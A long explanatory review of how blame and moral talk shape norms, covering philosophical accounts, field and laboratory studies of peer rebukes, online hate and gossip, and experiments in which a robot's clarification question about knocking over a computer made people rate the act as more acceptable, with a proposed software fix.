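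In *What's the Point of Silent Blame?*, Holgado (2019) objects that Fricker has not connected her account to unexpressed blame. Fricker answers that people can withhold blame just as they can withhold a warning. In *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, Brink and Nelkin (2024) doubt that function or communication can define blame, and look instead for a core that all its instances share.

Fricker has since offered her own definition of blame as a judgement that finds fault with someone and has accusatory force. A bus passenger who notices a man failing to offer his seat, but goes on reading her book, has judged him at fault without blaming him. If she tells him he is at fault, however calmly, she is accusing him, even if she begins with "I'm not blaming you, but". The dispute over silent blame matters more for defining blame than for explaining how it regulates conduct, since blame that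 nobody detects cannot change what other people expect.

Philosophers have written much less about praise than about blame. One explanation is that blame is more serious, because someone's reputation or liberty may depend on it. Praise can show as clearly as blame that a norm exists, but it can also suggest that standards are low. A teacher who warmly praises a student for not cheating implies that honesty was more than she expected, and the class may conclude that cheating is common.

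### Making people more responsive to reasons

Blame hurts, so it needs some justification. Vargas's *Building Better Beings* (2013) argues that practices of praise and blame are worth having because they make people better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them. Vargas judges the practice as a whole by the kind of agent it produces across a community over time. Earlier philosophers had justified blame by its influence on the person blamed, which seems to make it right to blame an innocent man whenever this would improve him, and pointless to blame someone who will never change. Similarly, teachers should give a bad essay a low mark even if its author is about to leave school and will learn nothing from it, because honest marking helps students in general.

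Vargas thinks that a person's capacity to respond to moral considerations depends partly on circumstances. He calls the circumstances that support or damage this capacity "moral ecology". For example, a nurse who is quick to notice neglect on a ward where staff discuss their mistakes may stop noticing it on a ward where everyone is exhausted and managers punish complaints. It may be fair to blame her, but reforming the second ward would probably prevent more neglect. Zhu and colleagues use "moral ecology" in a similar sense, since both uses concern how a setting affects people's character and abilities.

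Victoria McGeer likes much of this approach but thinks Vargas is wrong to treat his account of what makes someone a responsible agent as conceptually independent of his account of why it is worthwhile to hold people responsible. She argues that people have the relevant capacity partly because others hold them responsible. Suppose a teenager forgets to feed a neighbour's cat. Blaming him makes sense if hearing the complaint, explaining himself and getting another chance can make him more reliable, even if he is not reliable yet.

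Both views face an objection that some philosophers trace to Strawson. Good effects seem to be the wrong kind of reason for blame, because they do not show that the person did anything blameworthy. McGeer (2014) instead finds a consequentialist defence of responsibility practices in Strawson's essay. Vargas helps answer the objection by separating the practice of blame from single acts of blame. Good effects can be a reason to have the practice, while the reasons people give one another within it concern what the wrongdoer did and why. It is less clear what the practice should be for people whom blame reliably makes worse.

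### What a blamer needs to know

Psychologists have studied which facts about the wrongdoer people look for. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, begin by separating blame from the judgement that an act is wrong. People can get away with saying "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but not with "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". In their "path model", people who arrive at a judgement of blame usually settle four matters in order:

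1. whether an event violated a norm;
2. whether a person or group caused it;
3. whether they did so intentionally;
4. if they did, whether their reasons justified it; if they did not, whether they should have prevented it and whether they could have.

The model fits an experiment that Fincham and Shultz published in 1981. A prankster tries to hide someone's ring in a shampoo bottle, and the ring ends up down the drain. When the prankster dropped it there by accident, participants rated her blame 7.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. When a second person caused the loss on purpose, the prankster's blame fell to 5.6. It was 7.2 when the second person lost the ring by accident and the prankster could have foreseen this. Malle and colleagues interpret this as blame for what she should and could have prevented.

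However, Malle and colleagues fitted the path model to these results afterwards, and it does not easily explain some others. In a study of criminal liability, a gunman who shot at someone and missed scored 7.3 out of 11, and 7.4 if the victim then fled and died in an accident ten blocks from home. Malle and colleagues explain that people held him liable only for the attempt. In another study, a woman who tried and failed to burn her lab partner's hand received less blame if the partner then picked up a different piece of hot metal and burned herself than if nobody was hurt. For this result, they suggest that people averaged the blame for the attempt with zero blame for the injury, but averaging would have lowered the gunman's score as well. The two studies asked different questions, which may explain the difference, but the path model alone does not show when people will average.

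A community has good reason to expect critics to have *warrant*, meaning evidence that the accused deserves the blame. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* points out that false or excessive accusations can harm the critic and the community as well as the accused. Other people can check whether the accused caused the harm or could have prevented it. Malle and colleagues suggest that this makes private judgements more careful too, because someone who may have to defend an accusation must keep track of the evidence. The pressure does not always improve accuracy. People who complain about someone in his absence tend to give more detail than those who confront him, but they may also exaggerate his motives or the harm he did to win over their audience.

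### Standing to blame

The accused person also judges the blamer. Voiklis and Malle note that he has to work out the blamer's goals, knowledge and power to impose sanctions before he decides whether to deny or admit what he did. Even if he accepts that the charge is accurate, he may reply, "Who are you to talk?" This reply challenges the blamer's *standing*, which is that particular person's entitlement to blame him.

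Philosophers usually give hypocrisy, complicity and meddling as the grounds for losing standing to blame. A student who cheats in exams is a hypocrite if she blames a classmate for cheating. If she gave him the answers, she is complicit in his cheating. A person meddles when she blames people for something that is none of her business, such as how two strangers divide their housework. What counts as meddling is open to dispute. Christine Korsgaard argues that even a stranger's offence can be other people's business, because someone who breaks the law violates a decision that citizens made together. She thinks that something similar holds for moral blame in general.

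Most of the experimental evidence in *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* concerns hypocrisy and comes from five studies with 1,316 American participants in total. In one story, a chef ignores a customer's request for very little salt, and a colleague blames him. Participants rated the colleague's standing about 30 points lower, on a 100-point scale, if he had once made the same careless mistake than if he had taken care over a similar request. When the colleague was a head waiter, a record of rudeness to customers still lowered his standing by about 18 points. This suggests that participants judged the critic's general character as well as his commitment to the rule in question.

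In another story, a man blames a coworker for hitting his own dog. A critic who also hit his own dog scored about 44 points below one who owned no dog. A critic who owned a dog but never hit it scored only 6 points above the one without a dog, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People therefore seem to grant standing by default, at least to other people and for obvious wrongs, and to withdraw it when they learn something bad about the critic.

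Participants also thought a hypocrite's blame would be less effective and said they would be less willing to accept it. Evidence that it would change their behaviour less was mixed. The critic's record significantly affected how much they expected to improve in the story about the dog, but not in the story about the chef. All the participants were imagining how they would react. In the final study, a critic who admitted his past wrong and felt guilty about it regained some standing.

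In Bicchieri's terms, a hypocrite gives bystanders mixed evidence. The cheating student who condemns cheating shows that she expects honesty from others, which supports the normative expectation, but her own cheating weakens the empirical one. Her blame might therefore do little to strengthen the norm, even if her classmate accepts it.

### Defensiveness and conditioning

A common objection is that blame makes people defensive, and Malle and colleagues agree that it often does. People who are blamed may reject the blame, then criticise the blamer's evidence, standing or past conduct in return. Unhappy couples do this more than happy ones. Strangers have even less reason to hear each other out, because they have no relationship to repair. Malle and colleagues think blame works best when the blamer stays calm, appeals to values that both parties share and lets the offender explain, but they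 admit there is little empirical evidence about this.

Fricker replies that disproportionate blame fails by its own standard, because it produces resistance instead of remorse. In *What's the Point of Blame?* she accepts that even gentle blame might entrench bad behaviour in many everyday cases. If so, she says, people should drop the accusation and just say how the behaviour affected them. She doubts that such cases are typical, and cites research in which confronting people about racial bias led them to correct their behaviour. Her defence of blame depends on such failures being the exception.

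Another worry is that blame may work only by conditioning. Emma might stop joking about Miss Bates merely to avoid another rebuke from Knightley. Williams's proleptic mechanism makes this worry harder to dismiss, because it relies on the wish for someone's respect, which is not itself a reason to care about a neglected dog. Malle and colleagues would answer that a blamer who gives reasons treats the offender as able to follow norms on her own, and influences how she will decide next time. McGeer could add that children often begin by wanting approval and later learn to see the reasons for themselves.

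These replies are most convincing when the person blamed can argue back and sometimes win, as Emma did when Knightley conceded her point. They are much weaker where power is unequal. Fricker's own example is a father who firmly believes his daughters should not be educated and blames one of them for wanting to be. If she cares about his good opinion, his blame may bring her to accept his reasons. Even if he offers them as arguments and listens to her answers, earlier blame of the same kind may already have persuaded her that girls like her are not owed an education. Their moral understandings would then converge on a norm that wrongs her.

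## What studies of human groups show

Fricker's father and daughter are invented, as are most of the cases philosophers use to show how blame brings people's moral understanding closer together. Studies are needed to find out whether moral talk changes real groups, and the answer depends partly on what researchers measure. Suppose a popular student tells her class that cheating is wrong. Her classmates' private beliefs may change, so that they disapprove of cheating more strongly. The perceived norm may change, so that they keep their own opinions but conclude that the rest of the class disapproves. Their behavior may also change, so that they cheat less, perhaps only because they expect her to report them. Accounts of this research often treat these three outcomes as one, although any of them can change without the others.

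### How often people talk about morality

Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, compared how often people think they talk about morality with how often they do. They asked 581 American participants in several ways what share of their daily talk touched on morality, and the average answer was 21.5%. Another 542 people carried a recorder that captured short snippets of sound during their daily lives. Research assistants read all 50,961 transcribed snippets and found moral content in 4.7%. A machine-learning model detected it in 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts.

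These figures are not directly comparable, because participants estimated the share of their conversations that touch on morality, whereas the assistants judged snippets. If a couple spend one minute of a long dinner condemning a neighbour's affair, their conversation touches on morality, but most snippets from it would contain nothing moral. Atari and colleagues suggest that people also overestimate because a few memorable examples come to mind, or because they want to seem moral.

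The result also depends on what counts as moral content. The assistants looked for five broad concerns, such as care and purity, and for general words such as "wrong". They counted "I love you too sweet pea" as care and "Ew. That looks disgusting" as degradation, though neither obviously applies or enforces a norm. But transcripts leave out raised eyebrows and pointed silences. *Conversation Analysis and genre theory* counts gossip, compliments, proverbs and complaints as moral communication, and some of these contain no moral vocabulary. The people recorded were also unusual, and included breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated, and participants in a study of meditation.

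Explicit moral talk is probably a small part of what most people say. It could still have a large influence, since a group that mostly keeps its norms has little reason to mention them, and its members may notice a rebuke more because it is rare. But most experiments expose people to moral talk that is far more frequent or pointed than what they usually hear.

### Students who spoke against conflict

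The best-known field experiment took place in 56 New Jersey middle schools with 24,191 students. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016), in *Changing climates of conflict*, randomly assigned half of the schools to a programme called Roots. In each of these schools, they invited a small, random set of students to take a public stand against the kinds of conflict common there. The students spread their message through posters, wristbands and social media. According to the US National Science Foundation, the researchers avoided assemblies and lectures and let the students control the message.

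Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016) gives the most widely repeated result in its title. The 30% came from dividing an estimated reduction of 0.06 in the number of disciplinary reports of conflict by the comparison schools' average of 0.20. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2018), in their *Correction*, lowered the estimate to 25% because they had rounded the numbers before dividing and had divided an adjusted figure by an unadjusted one. They also noted that the overall effect was still not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the programme reduced conflict in the average school.

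There is more reason to think it matters who speaks. The researchers surveyed students to identify "social referents", those who attract more of their schoolmates' attention. The programme had a stronger effect where more of the invited students were referents. AcaWiki's *Changing climates of conflict*, a summary that uses the uncorrected figures, gives a 60% fall in reports where referents made up a fifth of the group. The researchers drew the groups at random, so the share of referents varied largely by chance, and it is hard to attribute the result to calmer schools having more of them. The referents also spread the perception that conflict was less normal.

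The experiment can't show how much of this was due to moral talk, because the students also had wristbands, posters and the help of adults. All the schools had volunteered, and a new state law required anti-bullying training for teachers but did not fund it. The staff who wrote the disciplinary reports presumably knew whether their school had the programme, which may have affected what they reported.

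Paluck and Shepherd had earlier tried a similar approach with 291 students at one school, where spoken words played a larger part. EGAP's *Brief 05* describes how the referents performed skits, read essays aloud and led small discussions about harassment. Students with more ties to these referents came to see the school's norms as less tolerant of harassment. They also harassed others less and defended victims more. The finding on private belief is harder to interpret, because having "less personal trouble with harassment" could mean that these students experienced less of it or that it bothered them less.

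The kind of referent also mattered. Students with more ties to the leaders of cliques were more likely to defend their peers, while those with more ties to widely known students were more likely to buy an anti-harassment wristband. Defending someone takes more courage than buying a cheap wristband, so people may need encouragement from close friends to do it.

Other programmes that rely on pupils' influence have had mixed results. One enlisted well-connected older pupils to teach a curriculum to younger ones, and it reduced disciplinary incidents among these pupils and their friends. But an evaluation of Mentors in Violence Prevention, which encourages bystanders to intervene against gender-based violence, found no change in bystanders' attitudes, motivation to intervene or behaviour. Poor implementation may partly explain this. *Participants' Roles in Bullying Among 7–11 Year Olds* (2025),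 which reports on a UK trial of the anti-bullying programme KiVa, tentatively supports the programme's model but concludes that more work is needed to get children to defend victims.

### Rebukes and appeals on social media

In the schools, people heard from students they knew, often for months. Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested a single rebuke from a stranger. He looked for white men on Twitter who regularly used offensive language and had just directed an anti-black slur at another user. He assigned 242 of them to a control group or to one of four groups that received a rebuke. Within a day of the slur, an account Munger controlled replied that such language hurts real people.

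Half of the accounts had a white cartoon face and a typically white name, and half had a black cartoon face and a typically black name. Within each half, some had at most ten followers and others had just over 500, which Munger had bought. Only three of the men accused the accounts of being bots.

The rebuke had a statistically significant effect only when it came from a white account with many followers. In the following week, the men rebuked by such an account used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, after adjustment for their earlier use. The difference was 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and Munger found no significant effect after two months. The other three kinds of account produced smaller reductions, which could easily have been due to chance.

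Munger concludes that a rebuke works when the speaker both belongs to the offender's group and seems influential. This fits the finding about social referents, but his evidence is weaker than it looks. He compared each kind of account with the control group and found an effect for only one kind, which does not show that the kinds differ from one another. Each group had only about 50 men. The reduction also appeared only among the 158 men who showed neither a real name nor a photograph, and it must have been harder to tell whether these men were white.

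He also suggests that the men changed their beliefs about what was acceptable online, but he measured only how often they used the slur. A man who simply felt watched for a few weeks would have behaved the same way.

Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, tried to reach people before they posted hate. They identified 73,136 users of X in Nigeria who had repeatedly engaged with hate against ethnic groups, grouped them into clusters of accounts that often mentioned one another, and randomized mainly by cluster. For 20 weeks, users in the treatment group could see advertisements in which Nigerian celebrities delivered a prosocial message, and about 46% of these users received at least one.

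Hateful posts and reposts fell by 2.5% in the treatment group relative to the control group. If the effect came only from those who received an advertisement, the reduction among them was about 5.5%. About three quarters of the effect persisted over the next four months, whereas the effect in Munger's study had disappeared after two months.

However, the treated users' total posting also fell, by 4.6%, and the fall in hateful posts was not significantly different from this. The campaign may therefore have made people use X less without making them disapprove more of ethnic abuse. The fall in hateful posts was also concentrated among users whose earlier posts contained relatively little hate. Jahani and colleagues found no significant reduction among the more hateful half.

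Jahani and colleagues found no sign that participants influenced one another, but participants had little opportunity to do so because only about 3% of the accounts they reposted belonged to the experiment. The researchers then studied 400 other accounts whose posts participants had often shared. For each additional percentage point of such an account's audience that was in the treatment group, participants reposted 2.9% less of its hateful content and people outside the experiment reposted 2.1% less, though the second estimate was not significant at the 5% level. The abstract's claim that hateful reposts fell by more than half for the most exposed accounts relies on multiplying these small effects by the percentage of the audience in the treatment group.

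Jahani and colleagues think people outside the experiment reposted less because X's ranking system showed them fewer of these posts. If so, they could have reposted less without changing their minds. Still, people who see less hatred may conclude that it is less common, which would weaken what Bicchieri calls the empirical expectation. The study did not measure what users thought others did or approved of.

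### Gossip and disapproval in the laboratory

Laboratory games allow a cleaner comparison because experimenters can change what people may tell one another and keep everything else the same. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) had 216 participants play in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 10 points, worth 2.5 cents each, and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended the round with 20 points. But each contributed point returned only half a point to its contributor, so any single player did better by contributing nothing.

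Every participant played three versions of the game, each for six rounds, and never met the same partner twice within a version. In the basic version, they learned afterwards what their partners had contributed. In the gossip version, they could also send a note about one of those partners to the people who would play with that partner next. The third version also let those who received the notes vote to exclude one person from the coming round.

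| Version | Average contribution in the first round (out of 10) | Average total over six rounds (out of 60) | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 | Fell |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 | Fell |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | Rose |

These effects are large. Contributions were higher in the gossip version than in the basic version, with a Cohen's *d* of about 0.75 based on the spread of individual totals, and adding the vote raised them further by a slightly larger amount. Participants used more than four fifths of their opportunities to send notes, mostly about people who had contributed less than the rest of their group.

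Contributions were already higher in the first round, before anyone had sent a note, so part of the effect came from knowing that others might talk. In the gossip version, contributions still fell. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that a warning about a selfish partner also makes people afraid of being exploited. In Bicchieri's terms, gossip can strengthen the normative expectation while weakening the empirical one, since a note that condemns a selfish partner is also evidence that people are selfish.

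The vote dealt with this problem by letting the others exclude the person they had heard about. Excluded people gave about 2.9 points more when they returned than before, while others increased their contributions by about 0.3 over the same period. Exclusion reduced earnings at first, because there were fewer contributors and the experimenters multiplied a three-person fund by only 1.5. By the final round, though, groups were earning more in this version than in any other.

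In these games, people who earned a bad reputation could also lose money, so the results don't show what words can do alone. Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Anticipated Verbal Feedback Induces Altruistic Behavior* (2008) comes closer to showing this. One player divided a sum of money with an anonymous recipient, who had no say. In one condition, the recipient could send a written message after learning of the division, but it could not affect anyone's payment. With messages allowed, the share of players who gave nothing fell from about 40% to about 20%, and the share who divided the money equally rose from about 30% to about 50%. Recipients who got nothing usually replied with disapproval, sometimes in foul language, and those who got half usually sent praise. Players made their decisions before receiving any message, so the expectation of one must have changed their behaviour.

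Neither experiment measured whether participants came to think selfishness was wrong. Studies of prejudice have asked about opinions more directly. Zitek and Hebl (2007), cited by Munger, found that social pressure changed what people said about prejudice more when the norm was unclear, as with prejudice against obese people, and that the effect could last up to a month. This supports the idea that a remark has the most effect where people are unsure how a norm applies. But people may report opinions they don't hold. McDonald and Crandall (2015) note that psychologists regard attitudes formed under group pressure as less genuine and often conflicted.

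### A court ruling and online outrage

Institutions make moral statements too. In June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage. Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the ruling. Afterwards, people thought that other Americans supported same-sex marriage more than before, but their own attitudes had not changed. The ruling applied to the whole country, so there was no comparison group, and other news from those weeks may have contributed to the shift.

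Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment in which presenting a favourable ruling as likely shifted participants' own attitudes as well as their view of the norm. The results may have differed from the survey's because participants in the experiment answered straight after reading about the ruling, while those in the survey had heard many other opinions about it over several weeks.

Paluck had seen a similar difference between what people believed and what they perceived as the norm in Rwanda after the genocide. The Association for Psychological Science reports that a radio show about an interethnic couple led people to see such relationships as normal. This appeared to influence their behavior without necessarily changing their personal beliefs.

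Moral talk can also change the norms for moral talk. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People who received more positive feedback, such as likes, for expressing outrage became more likely to express it again. The researchers also controlled the feedback in two experiments with 240 participants in total, and the results supported this interpretation. People also adjusted to how much outrage was usual in their network, and feedback affected them less where outrage was already common.

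These results concern how people condemn wrongdoing and don't show whether the people condemned behave any better. Users may also learn to express outrage they don't feel. A network could therefore develop a strong norm of condemning some kind of conduct while that conduct stays as common as before.

### Which outcome changes most reliably

Perceived norms changed in each of the studies above that clearly measured them, including the two in schools, the one in Rwanda and the one on the court ruling. They might be easier to change than beliefs because a student who says publicly that harassment is wrong shows her schoolmates at once where she stands, but may give them no reason to change their own minds.

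One weakness of this evidence is that Paluck was an author of all four studies. Survey wording can also easily influence people's reports of what others think, and students who have just taken part in an anti-harassment programme know what the researchers hope to hear. Replications by other groups would be more useful than another study of the same kind.

Moral talk changed behaviour too, but by very different amounts. Hateful posts in Nigeria fell by 2.5%, while contributions in the cooperation game more than doubled once players could gossip about and exclude one another. The two figures are not directly comparable, because users of X can scroll past a video, whereas players in the laboratory knew that their next partners might read a note about them and refuse to play. Still, the difference suggests that talk influences people more when it comes from someone they have to deal with again,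 or when it affects how others will treat them later.

The evidence on private belief is the most mixed. Attitudes to same-sex marriage changed in the experiment but not in the survey. Larson and Lewis (2026) asked people in 16 Ugandan villages to take the perspective of nearby refugees. Participants had warmer attitudes immediately afterwards, on average. Two to three weeks later, substantial further change had taken place through the villages' social networks. The exercise did not condemn anyone, so it provides little evidence about blame, but the results suggest that researchers can miss a change in belief if they measure it before people have had time to talk.

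Overall, these studies fit Bicchieri's account better than Stevenson's, in which approval passes from one person to the next. People in the studies changed their view of the group more readily than their own attitudes, though approval may well spread as Stevenson describes over years or in families. Few of the studies test whether the changed perception caused the change in behaviour. In the New Jersey schools, for example, referents may have changed what their friends thought was normal and separately persuaded them to stop fighting.

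### When condemnation backfires

Munger's experiment provides the clearest case of a rebuke making things worse. Among the 84 men who showed a real name or photograph, those rebuked by a black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day in the following week than the control group.

Munger had expected these men to respond more than the anonymous ones because he thought they would care more about their standing on Twitter. He explains the opposite result with a theory that anonymity makes people see themselves less as individuals and more as members of a group, and so respond more strongly to its norms. The explanation is plausible, but this subgroup had only about 17 men in each condition, and they had chosen how much to reveal about themselves. The increase should count only as a warning until a larger study replicates it.

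Psychologists call such resistance *reactance*. Munger saw it in some of the replies, which were extremely abusive. He thinks it may also have hidden part of the effect in the first week, when some men used the slur in their replies. Around 30% of the men replied, and neither the rate nor the hostility of the replies differed between the kinds of account. But the men rebuked by popular white accounts still reduced their use of the slur overall, so an angry reply is a poor predictor of whether a rebuke will fail.

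Moral appeals can also be less effective when they are more personal or more intense. Munger cites a study of fundraising calls for an LGBTQ organization, in which callers who said they belonged to the group were less effective than those who did not. Atari and colleagues cite evidence that moral language makes people more likely to share a post, but that too much makes them less likely to.

Public condemnation may also fail because it can make an offence seem common, a problem the gossip game illustrates. Someone who complains that everybody in the office fiddles their expenses is expressing disapproval but also telling new colleagues that fiddling is normal. Players in the game could exclude the person they had been warned about. People in an office usually can't, but they can give new colleagues less reason to start fiddling by complaining about one specific offence and adding that most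 people fill in their forms honestly.

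## Experiments in which a robot's question weakened a norm

A robot that asks which of two computers it should knock over gives no sign of disapproval, unlike a person who complains that everybody cheats on their expenses. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the Colorado School of Mines published three small experiments on such questions. After reading or watching an exchange in which a robot asked one, people rated the damage as more acceptable than they had a few minutes earlier. It is less certain that the robot's question, rather than something else in the exchange, changed their ratings.

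### Why a robot would ask

Robots asked such questions because their software settled what a speaker meant before it checked whether the act was allowed. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* describes this process in DIARC, a software system for controlling robots. As far as Jackson and Williams knew, it was the only one that could both ask for clarification and check acts against moral rules. When someone speaks, DIARC turns the sound into text and the text into a logical formula. It works out whether a phrase such as "Can you get the ball?" is really a request, and then looks for the object that each phrase refers to. If it finds exactly one, it passes the act to a component called the goal manager, which rejects anything forbidden. If it found two equally likely objects, it used to ask the speaker straight away to choose between them, so the goal manager had nothing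 to check until the speaker answered.

This order rarely causes problems. A robot that is told to bring "the cup" and can see two cups should ask which one, because asking is less trouble than fetching the wrong cup. Jackson and Williams note that designers had mostly considered harmless requests like this.

The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation suggests why the same question misleads people when the request is a bad one. Grice held that cooperative speakers keep to what is relevant and give no more information than the conversation requires, and the same applies to what they ask. If the robot is going to refuse whichever computer the person means, the answer makes no difference, so a cooperative speaker would not ask. People who assume the robot is cooperative will therefore conclude that it would knock over at least one of the computers. Accommodation leads to the same conclusion,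 but Grice's theory shows more clearly that people who think the robot asks its questions mechanically have no reason to draw it.

### Two text studies

Williams and colleagues recruited 47 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants imagined a robot with "rudimentary ethical training" in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. They answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Next they imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the left one or the right one. Then they answered the same questions again.

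| Question | Average before | Average after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it be permissible for the robot to destroy one of the computers? | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1069 |
| Would the robot believe that it was permissible? | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1319 |
| Would the robot obey an order to do it? | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1099 |

Afterwards, the average rating for destroying a computer was still slightly on the impermissible side of 4, the midpoint of the scale. The standard deviation of answers to the first question rose from 1.8 to 2.4, which suggests that some people changed their ratings a lot while others hardly changed them.

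Everyone in this study read the same exchange, so the study could not show what caused the change. People asked the same question twice within a few minutes may assume that their second answer should differ. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, therefore added a control group. Of 60 new participants, 31 read about an order to destroy the computer and 29 read about an order to inspect it. In both cases, the robot asked which computer. Ratings rose more in the "destroy" group, with a Bayes factor of 9398 for what the robot would believe and 107 for what participants believed themselves.

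### The video study

Participants in the text studies had to imagine the robot. For their 2019 experiment, Jackson and Williams filmed a real one, a 1.2-metre-tall humanoid called Pepper. They recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded two who could not pick out Pepper from pictures of four robots, leaving 29 in each group.

All participants first read that robots should behave ethically and should not intentionally damage property. They then watched a 15-second video in which a person asks the robot, Pepper, whether Dan's experiment is still running. Pepper answers that it has been running all night and gestures towards one of two computers. The video introduced Pepper and showed that the computers mattered.

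Participants then gave two ratings on a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They rated whether the robot would believe it was permissible to knock over one of the computers, and whether they themselves believed it would be permissible for the robot to do so. Both averages were low, with 95% credible intervals of 2.4 to 3.4 for the robot's view and 1.8 to 2.6 for their own.

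The next video lasted ten seconds. In the control group's version, the person says "Please inspect the computer" and Pepper asks whether it should inspect the one on the left or the one on the right. In the other version, both say "knock over" instead of "inspect". Jackson and Williams chose knocking over a computer because it is plainly wrong, Pepper looks capable of it, and it was unlikely to bring back painful memories, as a scene of someone getting hurt might. Afterwards, everyone gave the same two ratings again.

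Ratings rose more in the "knock over" group than in the control group. The Bayes factor was 331.1 for the robot's view and 309.6 for participants' own view. For both, the groups differed by about one standard deviation of people's individual changes (95% credible interval roughly 0.5 to 1.6), which is not the same as one point on the rating scale. If the changes follow a bell-shaped curve, a randomly chosen person from the "knock over" group would have moved further towards "permissible" than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 77% of the time. Anything from 63% to 87% is plausible, so the study gives much stronger evidence that the groups differed than of how large the difference was.

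Jackson and Williams also tested whether the video study repeated the result of the controlled text study, using the effect found in the text study as their prediction. The video data were about 2,100 times more probable under this prediction than under the hypothesis of no effect for participants' own view, and about 1,800 times more probable for the robot's view. The "knock over" group changed about as much as the group that had read about destroying a computer, though the evidence for this similarity was weak (a Bayes factor of 0.3).

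They suggest that a robot may influence people who watch a conversation with it as much as those who take part. But participants in the text study only imagined talking to a robot, so the comparison is weak evidence about real conversations.

If Grice's theory explains the effect, people who know how robots work should be less affected. Jackson and Williams considered this possibility and found no sign of it, but their study could not really test it because only six of the 58 participants rated their experience with robots and artificial intelligence at 4 or higher out of 7.

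### What else could have changed the ratings

Only one group heard anyone propose to damage a computer. The person who proposed it seemed to work in the laboratory, knew about Dan's experiment and asked politely. Viewers could reasonably have assumed that this person had a good reason, for example that the computer was already broken. If so, the human's request would have raised the ratings, and Pepper's question may have had no effect.

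Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request could have caused the change. They argue against the possibility that knocking over the computer was harmless in this case, because participants had clearly rated the act as impermissible at the start. However, participants gave those ratings before they heard the request, so the ratings can't show what they thought once a sensible colleague had made it. *Agency and Influence*, Jackson's doctoral thesis (2022), describes the problem more fully and proposes collecting the first ratings after the human's request but before the robot's question, so that any further rise could not be due to the request alone. According to the 2019 paper, the alternative explanations were to be tested in the near future, but the thesis lists them again, still unresolved.

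Another possibility is that participants grew used to the idea of knocking over a computer. Both groups rated this act twice, so comparing them removes the effect of answering twice. But the experimental group heard the act mentioned two more times, in the request and in the question. These participants could also guess more easily what the researchers were interested in, because their video was about the act they had to rate.

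It is also unclear how far the ratings measured a norm. Participants rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to knock over a computer. They could have become more lenient about this robot in this laboratory without becoming more lenient about people who damage equipment. Nobody asked them what they thought other people would do or approve of, although on Bicchieri's account these expectations sustain a social norm. They gave their second ratings straight after a ten-second video, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted until the next day. It also didn't measure behaviour, and Jackson and Williams say that robots' influence would be much more worrying if it changed what people do.

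The result for what people thought the robot's view was is easier to accept, because Pepper's question is direct evidence of what Pepper is willing to do, whereas a person's request is some evidence of what that person wants. Even if people's own moral views never changed, they would wrongly believe that the robot was willing to do something it would have refused to do.

### Checking before asking

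This false belief is reason enough to change the software. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* presents a method that checks every possible meaning of a request before the robot replies. It has four steps:

1. List the acts that the speaker might mean. For "Knock over the computer", these are knocking over the left computer and knocking over the right one.
2. For each act, make a temporary copy of what the robot knows about the world and simulate the act there. This involves reasoning about causes and effects rather than physics. The software looks for a sequence of actions that would achieve the result and assumes that each action succeeds.
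3. If the robot can do the act without any forbidden action or forbidden result, put it on a list *A* of acceptable acts. Otherwise, put it on a list of rejected acts and record the reason.
4. Choose a reply according to the number of acts in *A*. If there are none, explain why the robot cannot do each of the rejected acts. If there is one, say that this is what the speaker presumably meant and start doing it. If there are two or more, ask the speaker to choose among those and leave out the rejected ones.

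Jackson and Williams demonstrated the method with a simulated robot and a few notebooks and vases, but it works the same way for the two computers. In the last row of this table, a rule protects only the left computer, because Dan's experiment is running on it.

| Request | Acts in *A* | Robot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Inspect the computer" | Inspect the left one; inspect the right one | Asks which of the two the person means |
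| "Knock over the computer" | None | Says that it cannot knock over either computer, because knocking over is forbidden |
| "Switch off the computer" | Switch off the right one | Says that it assumes the person means the right one and that it cannot switch off the left one, then switches off the right one |

When the person asks the robot to knock over the computer, it no longer asks a question, so hearers have nothing to accommodate. It also rejects both acts at once, which leaves neither in doubt.

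The method depends on the rules people have given the robot. Even if no rule forbids knocking things over, the simulation can still reject the act if the software lists a damaged computer among the act's effects and a rule forbids damaging computers. If either the effect or the rule is missing, the robot will ask which computer to knock over, as before.

When only one act is acceptable, the robot starts work without waiting for an answer, which creates a different risk. If the person meant a third computer that the robot cannot see, the robot will switch off the wrong one. Jackson and Williams accept this risk because the robot has at least checked that the act is permissible, and because constant requests for confirmation would slow down people who mean well. They suggest that the robot wait for confirmation when a mistake would have serious consequences.

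The list of rejected acts also mixes what the robot must not do with what it cannot do. A robot too weak to push over a computer might give only that reason for refusing. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues warn in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* that people may take such a reply to mean that the robot sees nothing wrong with the act and would do it if it could. The false impression that the method was meant to prevent would then return, even though the robot had asked no question.

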